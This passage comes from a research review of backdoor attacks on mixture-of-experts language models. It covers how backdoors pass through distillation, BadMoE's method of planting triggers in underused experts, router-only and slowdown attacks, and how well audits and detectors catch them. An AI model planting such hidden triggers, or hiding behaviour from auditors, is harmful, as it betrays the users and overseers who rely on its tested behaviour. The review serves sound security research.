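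where $H(p)$, the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, does not depend on the student. With unlimited samples, sampled text would therefore lead to the same student as full probabilities. With few samples, the difference is large. Suppose a word in the prompt raises the teacher's probability of beginning with a refusal from zero to 1%. The full probabilities show this 1% every time the word appears. Sampled text shows it as one refusal in about 100 responses, and the other 99 give almost no sign of it.

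When the student writes the text, it seldom produces passages that lead to a behaviour it has not learned, although an unusual prompt could still activate the relevant expert. Engineers using this method also often minimise the reverse divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ instead of the forward divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$. Suppose the teacher gives an unusual token a probability of 10% and the student gives it almost none, while the two agree on the relative odds of all other tokens. The forward divergence grows without limit as the student's probability for that token approaches zero. The reverse divergence never exceeds 0.105 nats, and its gradient barely raises the student's probability for the token.

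Two comparisons, neither of which measured rare behaviour, give mixed evidence on whether these choices improve average quality. *Every Expert Matters* (Kim, Chu and Yang, 2025) distilled mixture-of-experts teachers into a small dense student, which has no separate experts. With one teacher, training on text the student generated and using the reverse divergence raised the average score from 20.92 to 25.07. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) changed only the divergence, and the reverse version lowered average accuracy from 43.4% to 37.2%. Its student predicted text very badly at the start, which may have made the reverse divergence less useful for training.

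### Experts that the router does not select for a token

Kim, Chu and Yang argue that ordinary distillation fails to pass on much of the knowledge in a mixture-of-experts teacher. They used three Llama-MoE models as teachers, with 8 or 16 experts per layer and two or four selected per token. In most layers, the selected experts received less than half of the router's total probability before their scores were rescaled. The researchers take this as a sign that the unselected experts hold useful knowledge.

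The figure is less striking when compared with uniform routing. If a router gave every expert the same probability, the selected experts would hold only 25% of the total in two of the models and 12.5% in the third. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty for uneven load may also have spread the probabilities out.

A better test was to run more of the teacher's experts during distillation. They took the teacher that normally selects 4 of 16 experts and raised this number in steps. The student's score improved with more experts, except when all 16 ran, while the teacher's own score did not consistently improve. They then developed two methods from this result:

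- Knowledge augmentation runs all but one of the experts in each layer. It usually leaves out the expert with the lowest score, but 5% of the time it draws the set at random according to the router's probabilities. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores it twice.
- The student-aware router method runs every expert. Before each training step, it adjusts the teacher's router, and nothing else in the teacher, to bring the teacher's predictions closer to the student's.

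The table shows average ROUGE-L scores on five sets of instructions. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a response shares with a reference answer. All columns except the second and third use the student's own text.

| Experts selected by the teacher | Teacher | Fixed text | Student's text | All experts | Knowledge augmentation | Student-aware router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
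| 4 of 16 | 24.75 | 20.92 | 25.07 | 25.32 | 25.71 | 25.91 |
| 2 of 8 | 24.76 | 20.91 | 24.28 | 24.78 | 26.16 | 25.64 |
| 2 of 16 | 23.77 | 20.50 | 24.65 | 24.36 | 25.31 | 25.44 |

Compared with normal routing on the student's text, knowledge augmentation gained between 0.64 and 1.88 points, and the student-aware router between 0.79 and 1.36. Each score is an average over evaluations with five random seeds, which doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Even if the gains are real, they may not come from knowledge in the unselected experts, since simply running every expert gained at most half a point and lowered the score for one teacher.

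Knowledge augmentation also updates the student twice on each response, which could account for part of its gain. Reducing the share of random draws from 5% to 1% left the average unchanged, so the randomness seems to matter little. The student-aware router may help mainly by making the teacher easier to imitate. Many of the students scored higher than their teachers, so ROUGE-L does not directly measure how much knowledge the teachers passed on.

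Kim, Yun and colleagues repeated the basic test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger teacher with 128 experts per layer. They distilled it into a dense model of 3.3 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of web text, and varied how many experts the teacher ran on each token.

| Experts run per token | Student's average accuracy on five benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| 8 (normal) | 43.41% |
| 16 | 44.11% |
| 32 | 43.63% |
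| 64 | 42.71% |
| 96 | 42.39% |
| 128 (all) | 41.78% |

Doubling the number of active experts gained 0.70 points, while running every expert lost 1.63. Kim, Yun and colleagues concluded that the gain did not justify roughly doubling the teacher's computation in each mixture-of-experts layer, and kept normal routing for their longer training runs. The best setting also used a much smaller share of the experts than in the earlier study, where using nearly all of them helped. One possible reason is that Llama-MoE's developers built its experts from an existing Llama model and then trained it further, so its experts may work together more readily than Qwen3's.

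### Experts that the router rarely selects at all

An expert that the router doesn't select for one token may still be one of the most used in the model. In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, an expert with average usage is not selected for 93.75% of tokens. The tests with extra experts therefore mostly show what happens when ordinary experts run more often.

Running 16 experts instead of 8 raises the total usage in a layer from 800% to 1,600%, but the extra places go to the experts with the next highest scores, so an expert that always scores near the bottom still doesn't run. Only running all 128 experts is certain to include it, and its output then receives a very small weight. Most of the tokens would also be unlike those the router normally sends to it, so little of the expert's specialised work would reach the student.

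Another experiment by Kim, Yun and colleagues comes closer to the question. They did not start their student from random weights. In each layer, they chose eight of the teacher's experts, copied their weights and joined them into one dense feed-forward network, and then began distillation. They compared several ways of choosing the eight. Choosing by usage, or by closely related measures, gave an average accuracy of about 37%. Choosing by conditional probability gave about 40%. This is the average probability that the router gives an expert on only those tokens for which it selects the expert:

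$$s_i = \frac{\text{total router probability of expert } i \text{ on tokens that select it}}{\text{number of tokens that select it}}$$

An expert can be valuable even if the router rarely selects it. Considering the size of each expert's output and avoiding experts that duplicate one another raised the average to 42–43%. The experts chosen this way overlapped with the most used experts by at most 8%.

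The advantage persisted after 4 billion tokens of distillation. The student that started with the best choice of experts averaged 58.1%, and the one based on usage averaged 53.5%. On MMLU, they scored 46.1% and 32.7%. Both students had the same teacher and training text, so distillation did not make up for a worse initial choice of experts. The comparison is imperfect because the student based on usage started from 16 experts per layer, merged into eight groups.

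This is evidence that some less used experts are worth keeping, but the selected experts may not have been very rarely used. The researchers chose them using at most about a million tokens of Wikipedia text. An expert used on 0.001% of tokens would run on about ten of those, too few for a reliable average, and an expert that never ran would have no score.

Copying a tampered expert can also pass a backdoor to the student regardless of the transfer set, because the student starts with the altered weights. A selection rule that ignores usage is more likely to pick a rarely used expert than a rule that ranks experts by usage. But the copied expert would run on every token in the dense student, and further training would change it, so the backdoor might no longer work.

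### How much exposure an expert needs

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, give a mathematical account of how well one can learn individual experts from data. They assume that an input $x$ leads to a numerical output $y$, produced by a mixture of $K$ active experts plus random noise. A learner sees $n$ pairs of inputs and outputs and fits a model with the same structure. They divide the inputs into regions, within each of which the true model always uses one set of experts and the fitted model always uses one set. The total error is

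$$D_{\text{total}} = \Big(\sum_{C} w_C\,D_C^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $w_C$ is the probability that an input falls in region $C$, and $D_C$ is the error of the active experts and their gate weights there. If a region has a probability of one in a million and the fitted model is correct everywhere else, the total error is only a thousandth of the error in that region. The general theorem has the same form. Ignoring a set of rare regions adds at most a constant times the square root of their combined probability.

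A small total error is therefore weak evidence about a rare region. Rearranging the formula gives $D_C \le D_{\text{total}}/\sqrt{w_C}$. For a fixed set of regions, under the theory's conditions, the total error falls roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which makes the limit for one region

$$D_C \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n\,w_C}}$$

up to a constant. The quantity $n\,w_C$ is the expected number of examples in the region. Apart from the logarithm, a billion examples thus give no better guarantee for a one-in-a-million region than 1,000 examples would give for a region that covers all inputs. This is an optimistic reading, because the constants in the theorem can get worse as regions become rarer.

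The theory also shows why similar experts are hard to tell apart. For $K$ active experts, the error bound contains the factor $\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$, where $\Delta$ measures the smallest difference between any two experts. With eight active experts, halving that difference multiplies the bound by $2^{14}$, or about 16,000. If only one expert is active, the factor disappears, and the learner can recover the function that the router selects for each input. Even then, the learner needs further exposure to recover every expert's behaviour on all inputs, because the data contain no information about an expert on inputs that never activate it.

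A student model's task is easier in that it only has to match the teacher's combined output, without working out which expert produced which part. Full probabilities also contain much more information than one noisy output. But the theory assumes evenly distributed inputs, a known number of experts and a learner with exactly the right structure, none of which is true of a language model. Its results are upper bounds on error, so they do not prove that a learner needs this many examples.

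### Backdoors and a transfer set without the trigger

The same effect could help a defender. If the transfer set never contains the trigger, the teacher never produces the backdoored response, and the student may not learn it.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean Llama 2 students by training each student to match its teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a common set of instructions. The backdoors were of existing kinds and made the teachers answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The students' attack success rates were between 0.7% and 5.7%. Five of the teachers had fairly weak backdoors, with success rates between 10% and 37%, so there was little to pass on. The sixth case is more convincing, because the success rate was 93.3% in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. The trigger tokens appeared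 in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions.

But De Muri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive distillation. They used triggers made of several words that are individually common in likely transfer sets but rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of the harmful response, so the teacher still looks normal on the transfer set, but its probabilities repeatedly contain the association. Attack success rates in students reached up to about 60%, while most students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. The backdoor often survived even when the attacker had expected a different transfer set.

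*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared distillation from teacher probabilities with distillation from sampled text. The Qwen and Gemma teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. The students trained either on answers to Dolly, a public set of instructions, or on sequences of numbers. Neither dataset contained backdoor examples. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests, averaged over four students and four triggers. Before distillation, they refused 2.2% of these requests.

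| Training signal | Number sequences | Dolly instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled text | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Teacher probabilities | 9.9% | 31.0% |

Training the student on text sampled from the teacher passed on essentially none of the backdoor. When the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities on the Dolly dataset, triggers made of common words produced refusals 57.5% of the time on average and 85.5% in the worst case. Three triggers that were each a single unusual string averaged about 22%.

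This last figure conflicts with the results of De Muri and colleagues, and with those of Sumit and colleagues, who found no sign of the backdoor in any family of students when the transfer set contained no triggered prompts. Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict. Mansurov and colleagues had a language model judge whether a response was a refusal, because their students nearly always reworded the teacher's sentence and a search for the exact sentence found nothing. Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact sentence, so they could have missed reworded refusals.

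The 22% may also overstate how much of the backdoor was transferred. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered requests with clean ones, but not with requests containing a different odd string. Sumit and colleagues made this comparison, and several of their models refused almost as often for the wrong string as for the trigger. Some of the refusals Mansurov and colleagues counted could therefore be a general reaction to strange input. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most settings only once.

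### When triggered prompts enter the transfer set

An attacker may be able to place some prompts in a transfer set, for example by posting them where developers collect data. Sumit and colleagues studied this case by adding the trigger to 150 of 3,000 prompts. They measured a model's selectivity, defined as

$$S = A - \bar{C}$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the trigger and $\bar{C}$ is the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. To see what the teacher contributed, they also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones.

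| Model family | Trigger position in training | Selectivity with teacher | Selectivity without teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | End | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost entirely from the 150 examples. A developer who checked the teacher but not the training data would have missed the cause. The teacher mattered much more for triggers at random positions, and for Qwen, whose student was the smallest. With the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts were too few for Qwen, but 150 were enough.

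Most of the Qwen teacher's contribution came through its text. A student trained on the teacher's written answers, without its probabilities, reached a selectivity of 0.398. Its training data contained the same refusals on triggered prompts as the data for the student without a teacher, so the difference in selectivity must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns text in its own model family's style more easily than human text, which may leave it more capacity for the few unusual examples.

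A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. The Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but their distilled students refused only 10% to 14%. The students still refused at least 85% of requests that ended with the trigger, so an auditor who tested them only with the trigger in the middle would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

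### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. A teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. If this worked for any hidden behaviour, a transfer set without triggers would offer little protection.

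According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, and it depends on a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote the numbers stopped the student from acquiring the trait, and adding the direction to a teacher without the instruction passed the trait on to the student.

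Distillation also does not always pass on the trait exactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that preferred one colour often made their students more likely to choose a related one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the seven traits studied usually faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites another study that also found the effect only with this kind of training but regards it as part of the mechanism.

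Most of these experiments give the teacher its trait through an instruction or by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Either can affect every token the teacher writes, whereas a backdoor is meant to change the output only when the trigger appears. Mansurov and colleagues found a similar contrast between general knowledge and backdoors. They trained a teacher on practice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, then trained a small student only on that teacher's number sequences. The student scored 56.3% on new ARC questions, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had not been trained on the practice questions. Sampled number sequences from backdoored teachers did not pass on the refusals. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites one study in which a backdoor was passed on subliminally, so the contrast may not always hold.

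### A backdoor in experts that the transfer set seldom activates

The teachers in these three backdoor studies were all dense models. There appears to be no published experiment on distilling a teacher with a backdoor in underused experts.

If an attacker changes only experts that no token in the transfer set activates, the teacher's outputs on that set stay the same, just as changing expert D left the first token's output unchanged in the four-expert layer. A student that learns only from these outputs can't inherit the backdoor, even through subliminal learning, whether it trains on probabilities or sampled text. This argument fails if the attacker also changes the router or other parts that affect every token, or if the engineer copies the teacher's experts into the student.

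More realistically, the transfer set sometimes activates the modified experts but doesn't contain the trigger. Experts that are rarely used on the attacker's chosen task may be used often on other text. If the attack has slightly changed how they handle ordinary tokens, the teacher's probabilities will contain traces of the change, whose size is limited by the routing mass on those experts. An engineer needs a broad transfer set to pass on the abilities of specialised experts, but it would also expose the student to more of these traces. Triggers made from common words have shown that such traces can add up to a working backdoor in a dense model, but those triggers were designed to do this.

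An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by distilling the same backdoored teacher on two trigger-free transfer sets, one that often activates the modified experts and one that almost never does. It would also need a student distilled from the unmodified teacher for comparison, and tests with other unusual strings as well as the trigger.

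## Backdoors planted in underused experts

BadMoE, the attack by Wang and colleagues, plants a backdoor in experts that a model seldom uses on a particular task. The attack works well in most of their tests, but those tests are much weaker evidence that it works because the experts are underused.

### How BadMoE works

The attacker redistributes an open model. They can read its weights and watch its routing, but they know nothing about its training data. They plant the backdoor using public data for one task and advertise the model as especially good at that task. This claim can be true. In the first version of the paper, the backdoored Mixtral classified 92.4% of clean news articles correctly, compared with 86.3% for the original model. After release, the attacker can only act by putting the trigger into prompts. Since they need the weights, they can't attack a model offered only as an online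 service.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs clean examples of the task through the model, counts how often one layer selects each expert, and picks the least used ones, usually two.
2. They find a short trigger whose tokens the existing router sends to those experts.
3. They fine-tune the model on ordinary examples mixed with poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. This changes only the chosen experts and the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let each token draw on information from earlier tokens.

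The second step relies on the router responding mainly to the token itself rather than the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found this behavior, which lets the attacker insert the trigger anywhere in a prompt. Context still has some effect, so the same trigger may reach the experts less reliably in some texts than in others.

The router's weights stay the same throughout, but fine-tuning the attention layers could still shift the routing slightly, because those layers determine part of the router's input.

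The infected experts may process only the few tokens of the trigger, yet the backdoor changes the whole answer. The experts alter the vectors at the trigger's positions, and attention in later layers carries the change to tokens later in the prompt. Because the experts need to process only a few tokens, they can stay inconspicuous. Their usage remained below the median for the layer even when every input contained the trigger.

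It is less clear how much the experts and the attention layers each contribute to the attack. The first version of the paper compared the last token's vectors in the attacked layer with and without the trigger, and found that the two sets were clearly separate. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the infected experts control the layer. But a change these experts make at the trigger's position can reach the last token only in a later layer. The separation must therefore come from the retrained attention layers, unless the router also sent the last token to the infected experts. The infected experts still seem necessary, since restoring the original ones removed the attack in a later experiment.

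### What the routing mass limits

The routing-mass bound described earlier limits how much the infected experts can directly change their layer's output. If $S$ is the set of infected experts, and $E_i$ and $E_i'$ are the original and infected versions of expert $i$, the bound is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in S} g_i(x)\big(E_i'(x)-E_i(x)\big)\Big\| \;\le\; \delta \sum_{i\in S} g_i(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest change in any infected expert's output and the sum on the right is the routing mass. The inequality holds because a weighted sum of changes can't be larger than the sum of their weighted sizes.

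Suppose the infected experts have an average routing mass of 0.01 on clean text from the task and 0.6 on the trigger's tokens. With the same $\delta$, the largest possible effect on the trigger's tokens is 60 times the largest possible average effect on clean text. The argument for choosing underused experts is that the attacker can change them a great deal while hardly affecting the model's ordinary performance on the task.

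The bound leaves out the changes to the attention layers, which act on every token. It is also an upper bound, and the real effect on clean text may be far smaller, because an expert's output can change a lot on the trigger and hardly at all on other inputs. The third step trains for this by including ordinary examples. If that training succeeds, the attacker has less need to target an expert with low routing mass.

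The first version of the paper made a different theoretical argument. It proved that, in a simplified layer with two active experts, one expert determines the layer's output if its weights grow without limit while the other's stay bounded. This is true of any expert, however often the model uses it, and fine-tuning doesn't produce unlimited weights. The proof therefore provides little evidence about whether underused experts are good places for a backdoor.

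The revision also changes the term for the targets from "dormant experts" to the narrower "task-underutilized" experts. The first version says that dormant experts remain largely inactive during normal use. The newer term fits the method better, because both versions measure usage only on the task under attack.

### How often the attack succeeds

The first version tested BadMoE on six data sets, with 1% of the training data poisoned. In four of them, the model labels a review as positive or negative (SST-2 and IMDB), a news article by topic (AGNews) or a post by emotion (Twitter). For these, the attacker wanted a particular label. For the other two, which involve summarizing conversations (SAMSum) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), the attacker wanted a refusal. The table compares BadMoE's attack success rates with those of the best of four backdoor methods not designed for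 mixture-of-experts models.

| Data set | Mixtral: BadMoE | Mixtral: best other | OLMoE: BadMoE | OLMoE: best other | DeepSeek-MoE: BadMoE | DeepSeek-MoE: best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AGNews | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| IMDB | 98.4% | 65.6% | 100% | 53.1% | 99.9% | 56.0% |
| Twitter | 91.6% | 54.1% | 99.6% | 77.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
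| SAMSum | 85.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| SQuAD | 74.4% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

An ordinary backdoor usually does about as well as BadMoE on SST-2, AGNews and SQuAD. BadMoE's large leads are on IMDB and SAMSum, and on Twitter for two of the three models.

Some of the classification scores probably include inputs that already had the attacker's label. One ordinary method scored between 24.6% and 25.1% on AGNews for all three models, about what a backdoor that never worked would score if a quarter of the articles already had that label. Most of the ordinary methods' scores on IMDB are likewise close to 50%, so those backdoors probably failed almost completely on its long reviews.

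The revision reports a much lower success rate for Mixtral on Twitter data, 61.6% instead of 91.6%. Leaving out inputs that already had the attacker's label would explain at most a small part of the drop. The least successful method scored 41.7% on the same data, so at most about that share of inputs already had the label, and removing them would lower BadMoE's score only to about 86%. Other changes between the two versions must explain the rest, so the high scores in the table may depend on details of the set-up.

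The revision also reports results for a backdoor that makes a model begin its answers to general instructions from the Alpaca data set with an insult. With Mixtral, BadMoE succeeded on all 200 triggered prompts. Three ordinary poisoning attacks succeeded on 96.5% to 99% of triggered prompts, and an attack that edits the weights succeeded on 57.5%. An attacker who only wants a backdoor in Mixtral thus has simpler ways to get one. The ordinary methods' near-zero scores on SAMSum also look like a problem with that task or with the training, since similar attacks can succeed when the output is free text.

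BadMoE has a clearer advantage when users write their prompts differently from the attacker. In the first version, Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions accompanying the SST-2 reviews and AGNews articles. On Mixtral, BadMoE then succeeded 98.4% of the time on SST-2 and 74.6% on AGNews. The best ordinary method reached 85.9% and 51.1%, and a backdoor with a rare-word trigger fell to 9.6% and 3.5%. On OLMoE, a backdoor trained on SST-2's single sentences also worked almost as well on IMDB's full reviews.

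The attack had little effect on ordinary performance. The revision compares each backdoored model with one fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. This matters because fine-tuning on one task can harm others even without a backdoor. On two unrelated tasks, the losses were as small as 0.39 points in summary quality for Mixtral and 2.83 percentage points in accuracy on classifying product reviews for OLMoE. In the first version, which compared the backdoored OLMoE with the original model, accuracy on the product reviews fell by about ten points.

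The backdoors also rarely activated without their triggers. The revision reports tests of the models on 2,464 trigger-free inputs, including text in 15 languages, programming problems, chat prompts and long documents. OLMoE and Mixtral never produced the insult, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once, on a news article. Zero cases in 2,464 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.156%, or about one in 640, for inputs of the same kind.

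### Does it matter that the experts are underused?

If the attack depended on rarely used experts, it should fail or become easy to notice with other experts. The first version of the paper tested this on AGNews by infecting two random experts and finding a new trigger for them. It also tried a trigger made of rare letters, not designed to reach any particular expert. The table also includes the ordinary rare-word backdoor, which is trained only into the attention layers.

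| Experts trained | Trigger | Success on Mixtral | Success on OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Rare word | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| Two underused experts | Rare letters | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Two random experts | Designed to reach them | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Two underused experts | Designed to reach them | 100% | 100% |

Matching the trigger to the experts made more difference than choosing underused experts. With underused experts, the matched trigger added 4 points for Mixtral and 10.6 for OLMoE. Replacing random experts with underused ones added only 0.6 points for Mixtral and 1.4 for OLMoE.

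Choosing underused experts might instead help to preserve clean accuracy. Mixtral's clean accuracy was 92.4% with either random or underused experts. OLMoE scored 92.1% with random experts and 93.0% with underused ones, compared with 92.6% after fine-tuning on clean data. Wang and colleagues call the drop from 92.6% to 92.1% noticeable, but it is only four articles if the test used 800, as the rounding of the scores suggests. Sampling error would be about a percentage point, so this test gives no good evidence that choosing underused experts preserves clean accuracy.

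Another experiment compared BadMoE with infecting every expert in the layer. Infecting every expert either damaged clean performance or produced a weak backdoor, depending on the model. However, that attack used the rare-letter trigger, while BadMoE used a matched one, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the choice of experts.

In Mixtral, the targeted experts still ran on about a fifth of clean tokens, close to the even share of 25%. A layer with only eight experts, two of which run on each token, has no very rarely used experts to target, yet the attack usually succeeded there too. Almost any test would have activated the targeted experts within the first few dozen tokens. The 2,464 trigger-free inputs probably activated them thousands of times without producing the insult.

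The revision includes a more direct test on OLMoE. Wang and colleagues chose two experts that ran relatively little on Alpaca, the data set under attack, but were the two most used in their layer on SAMSum. The attack succeeded in 499 of 500 cases on Alpaca. The researchers saw no loss of performance on SAMSum conversations without the trigger, even though the infected experts ran constantly there. They concluded that infected experts don't need to be underused on every data set, because the trigger brings out the malicious behaviour.

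This is a limited test, since the experts were still among the less used ones on the target task. But it shows that a backdoor can be dormant while the experts that hold it are active, as they were on SAMSum. An auditor who tested this model on conversations would have covered the infected experts very well and still found nothing.

Low usage probably gives an attacker some protection against certain defences, though this is a narrower advantage than escaping every ordinary test. For example, an expert that rarely runs on the target task gets little training when someone later fine-tunes the model on clean examples of that task.

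### Attacks that use busy or sensitive experts

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, an attack on mixture-of-experts models that chooses experts by how strongly they respond to poisoned training data rather than by how rarely they are used. The attacker trains a model on clean and triggered examples and finds, in each layer, the experts whose gradients (which determine how training adjusts the weights) differ most between the two. The attacker then retrains the model, letting triggered examples use only these "sensitive" experts while clean examples can use all of them.

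An expert gets no gradient from tokens it doesn't process, so this method is likely to favour experts the router already uses. It also selects between a fifth and three-eighths of each layer's experts in the three models tested, whereas BadMoE infects two experts in one layer.

Zhao and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, but they poisoned half of their training examples, compared with 1% in the main tests of BadMoE. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, a version of BadSwitch adapted to work without its control over routing had a low success rate. That may not be a fair test of the full attack, because restricting the routing is its central idea, but it does point to a practical difficulty. During training, the attacker knows which examples contain the trigger and can restrict their routing directly. A released model consists mainly of weights, so unless the attacker also supplies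 altered software, the router must have learned to send triggered inputs to the right experts.

*BadPatches* (Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach to BadMoE. It attacks image classifiers that divide a picture into small squares called patches and route each patch as a language model routes a token. Some of these classifiers save computation by discarding the patches with the lowest router scores, which are often background, so a trigger in the corner of a picture may never reach an expert. The attack therefore places small copies of the trigger on the main object, in patches that the router is likely to keep. The attacker only has to tamper with training images and their labels.

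The table shows success rates for a trigger made of black squares, with 0.05% of the training images poisoned. Both versions of the trigger change the same number of pixels.

| Model | Patches that experts process | Trigger in the corner | Trigger on the main object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6% | 84.5% |
| E³ | 30% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| pMoE | 25% | 58.5% | 96.6% |

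The placement helped in all four models, but discarded patches can't fully explain why. ViMoE processes every patch and still gained more than 70 points, while E³ discards 70% of patches and gained less than 10. Te Lintelo and colleagues also argue that patch boundaries break up ordinary triggers, but in ViMoE the corner square fits inside a single patch. Several copies on the main object may make a trigger easier to learn regardless of routing. The models were trained on different data sets, which makes the differences between them harder to interpret.

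The advantage depends on how much data the attacker can poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, the corner trigger succeeded at least 97.5% of the time in every model. With 0.01% poisoned, one combination of model and trigger succeeded 83.2% of the time, but the other eleven succeeded at most 35.2% of the time.

### Attacks that change only the router

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the router, leaving every expert unchanged. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (ICML 2026) describes fine-tuning only OLMoE's router on data that contained a trigger. The model then produced the target behaviour on about 99.8% of triggered inputs and kept its accuracy on clean ones.

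To find out how, the researchers identified the expert in each layer that the router selected unusually often for inputs containing the trigger, and prevented the router from selecting it. The rate of the target behaviour fell to about 23%, averaged over eight training runs. Blocking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the drop came from blocking a single expert in layer 2.

The original model already sent the trigger to this expert, but that route controlled the output only after the router was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can have this effect without changing the route because the router both chooses the experts and sets their gate weights, and because a change in one layer's output changes the input to every later layer.

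In this kind of backdoor, the relevant expert still computes exactly the function it learned in ordinary training, so the hidden behaviour isn't stored in an untested expert. An auditor who compared only the experts' weights with a trusted checkpoint would find no difference, so the comparison has to include the router. Blocking one expert per layer can also leave part of a backdoor in place, as the remaining 23% shows.

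*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a router attack that aims to slow a model down instead of changing its answers. Companies often spread a large model's experts over several graphics processors (GPUs). A layer can't finish until every GPU has done its share, so one overloaded GPU delays the rest. The attacker alters the router so that a trigger sends nearly all tokens to experts on the same GPU.

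The attacker chooses these experts by location, and their usage is ordinary. In the clean Mixtral model, the two target experts received 24.5% of all selections, almost exactly an even share. With the trigger, the targets in three models received between 92.3% and 95.6% of selections on four kinds of text. Without it, their share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of their share in the clean model.

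Zhang and colleagues then ran the altered Mixtral on four processors. The overloaded one did an estimated 49 times as much expert computation as each of the others. The effect on users was much smaller, presumably because expert computation is only part of the work. The wait for the first token rose by 43% for the slowest 1% of requests, and the number of tokens processed per second fell by 14%.

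The attack depends on the model's operator placing the experts where the attacker expects. It also leaves signs that are visible without the trigger. The altered Mixtral's accuracy on two standard tests was within 0.4 points of the original's, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 9.10 to 12.20. Comparing the model with a trusted checkpoint on a few thousand words of text might therefore show that it had been changed, but not what the change was.

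An operator can also monitor how evenly the processors share the work. An alarm set at 30% above an even share caught the attack when at least a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger, but missed it when only a tenth did. Retraining the router on ordinary text with a load-balancing penalty, which does not require knowing the trigger, then cut the target experts' share of triggered selections from 94.5% to 24.3%. This removed the backdoor but did not undo all the damage, since the repaired model's perplexity was still 11.15.

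## What backdoor detectors and expert removal achieve

Someone who downloads a model with a BadMoE backdoor can run it on ordinary text, count how often each expert runs, apply defences made for other language models, or compare the model with a clean copy. Wang and colleagues tried all of these against their own attack. No other group appears to have repeated their tests, so most of the evidence on defending language models against backdoors in underused experts comes from the attack's designers.

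### Ordinary inputs and usage counts

In the test on 2,464 trigger-free inputs described earlier, the backdoored DeepSeek-MoE produced the attacker's insult once. The backdoored OLMoE and Mixtral never produced it, and neither did any of the unmodified models, so an auditor could not use this test to tell whether OLMoE or Mixtral had been backdoored.

The insult from DeepSeek-MoE would be a warning sign if anyone saw it. It appeared once in 2,464 inputs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 inputs would produce an insult about a third of the time. But a single case is weak evidence of the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.230%. The auditor also couldn't identify the trigger from the insult.

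Counting expert usage does not help much. Wang and colleagues found that the infected experts' usage stayed below the layer's median even when every input contained the trigger.

In a separate test on 500 chat prompts, the trigger raised the usage of one infected OLMoE expert from 1.87% to 7.80% and of the other from 0.30% to 1.14%. Both stayed below the 12.5% that an even split would give each expert. An auditor who knew which prompts contained the trigger would notice a fourfold rise. But if only 1% of prompts contained it, the first expert's usage across all prompts would rise from 1.87% to about 1.93%.

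### Defences made for other language models

Wang and colleagues tested seven defences that were not designed for mixture-of-experts models:

- ONION deletes words from a prompt if the text looks much more natural to a small language model without them.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples.
- Pruning sets the weights that seem least important to zero.
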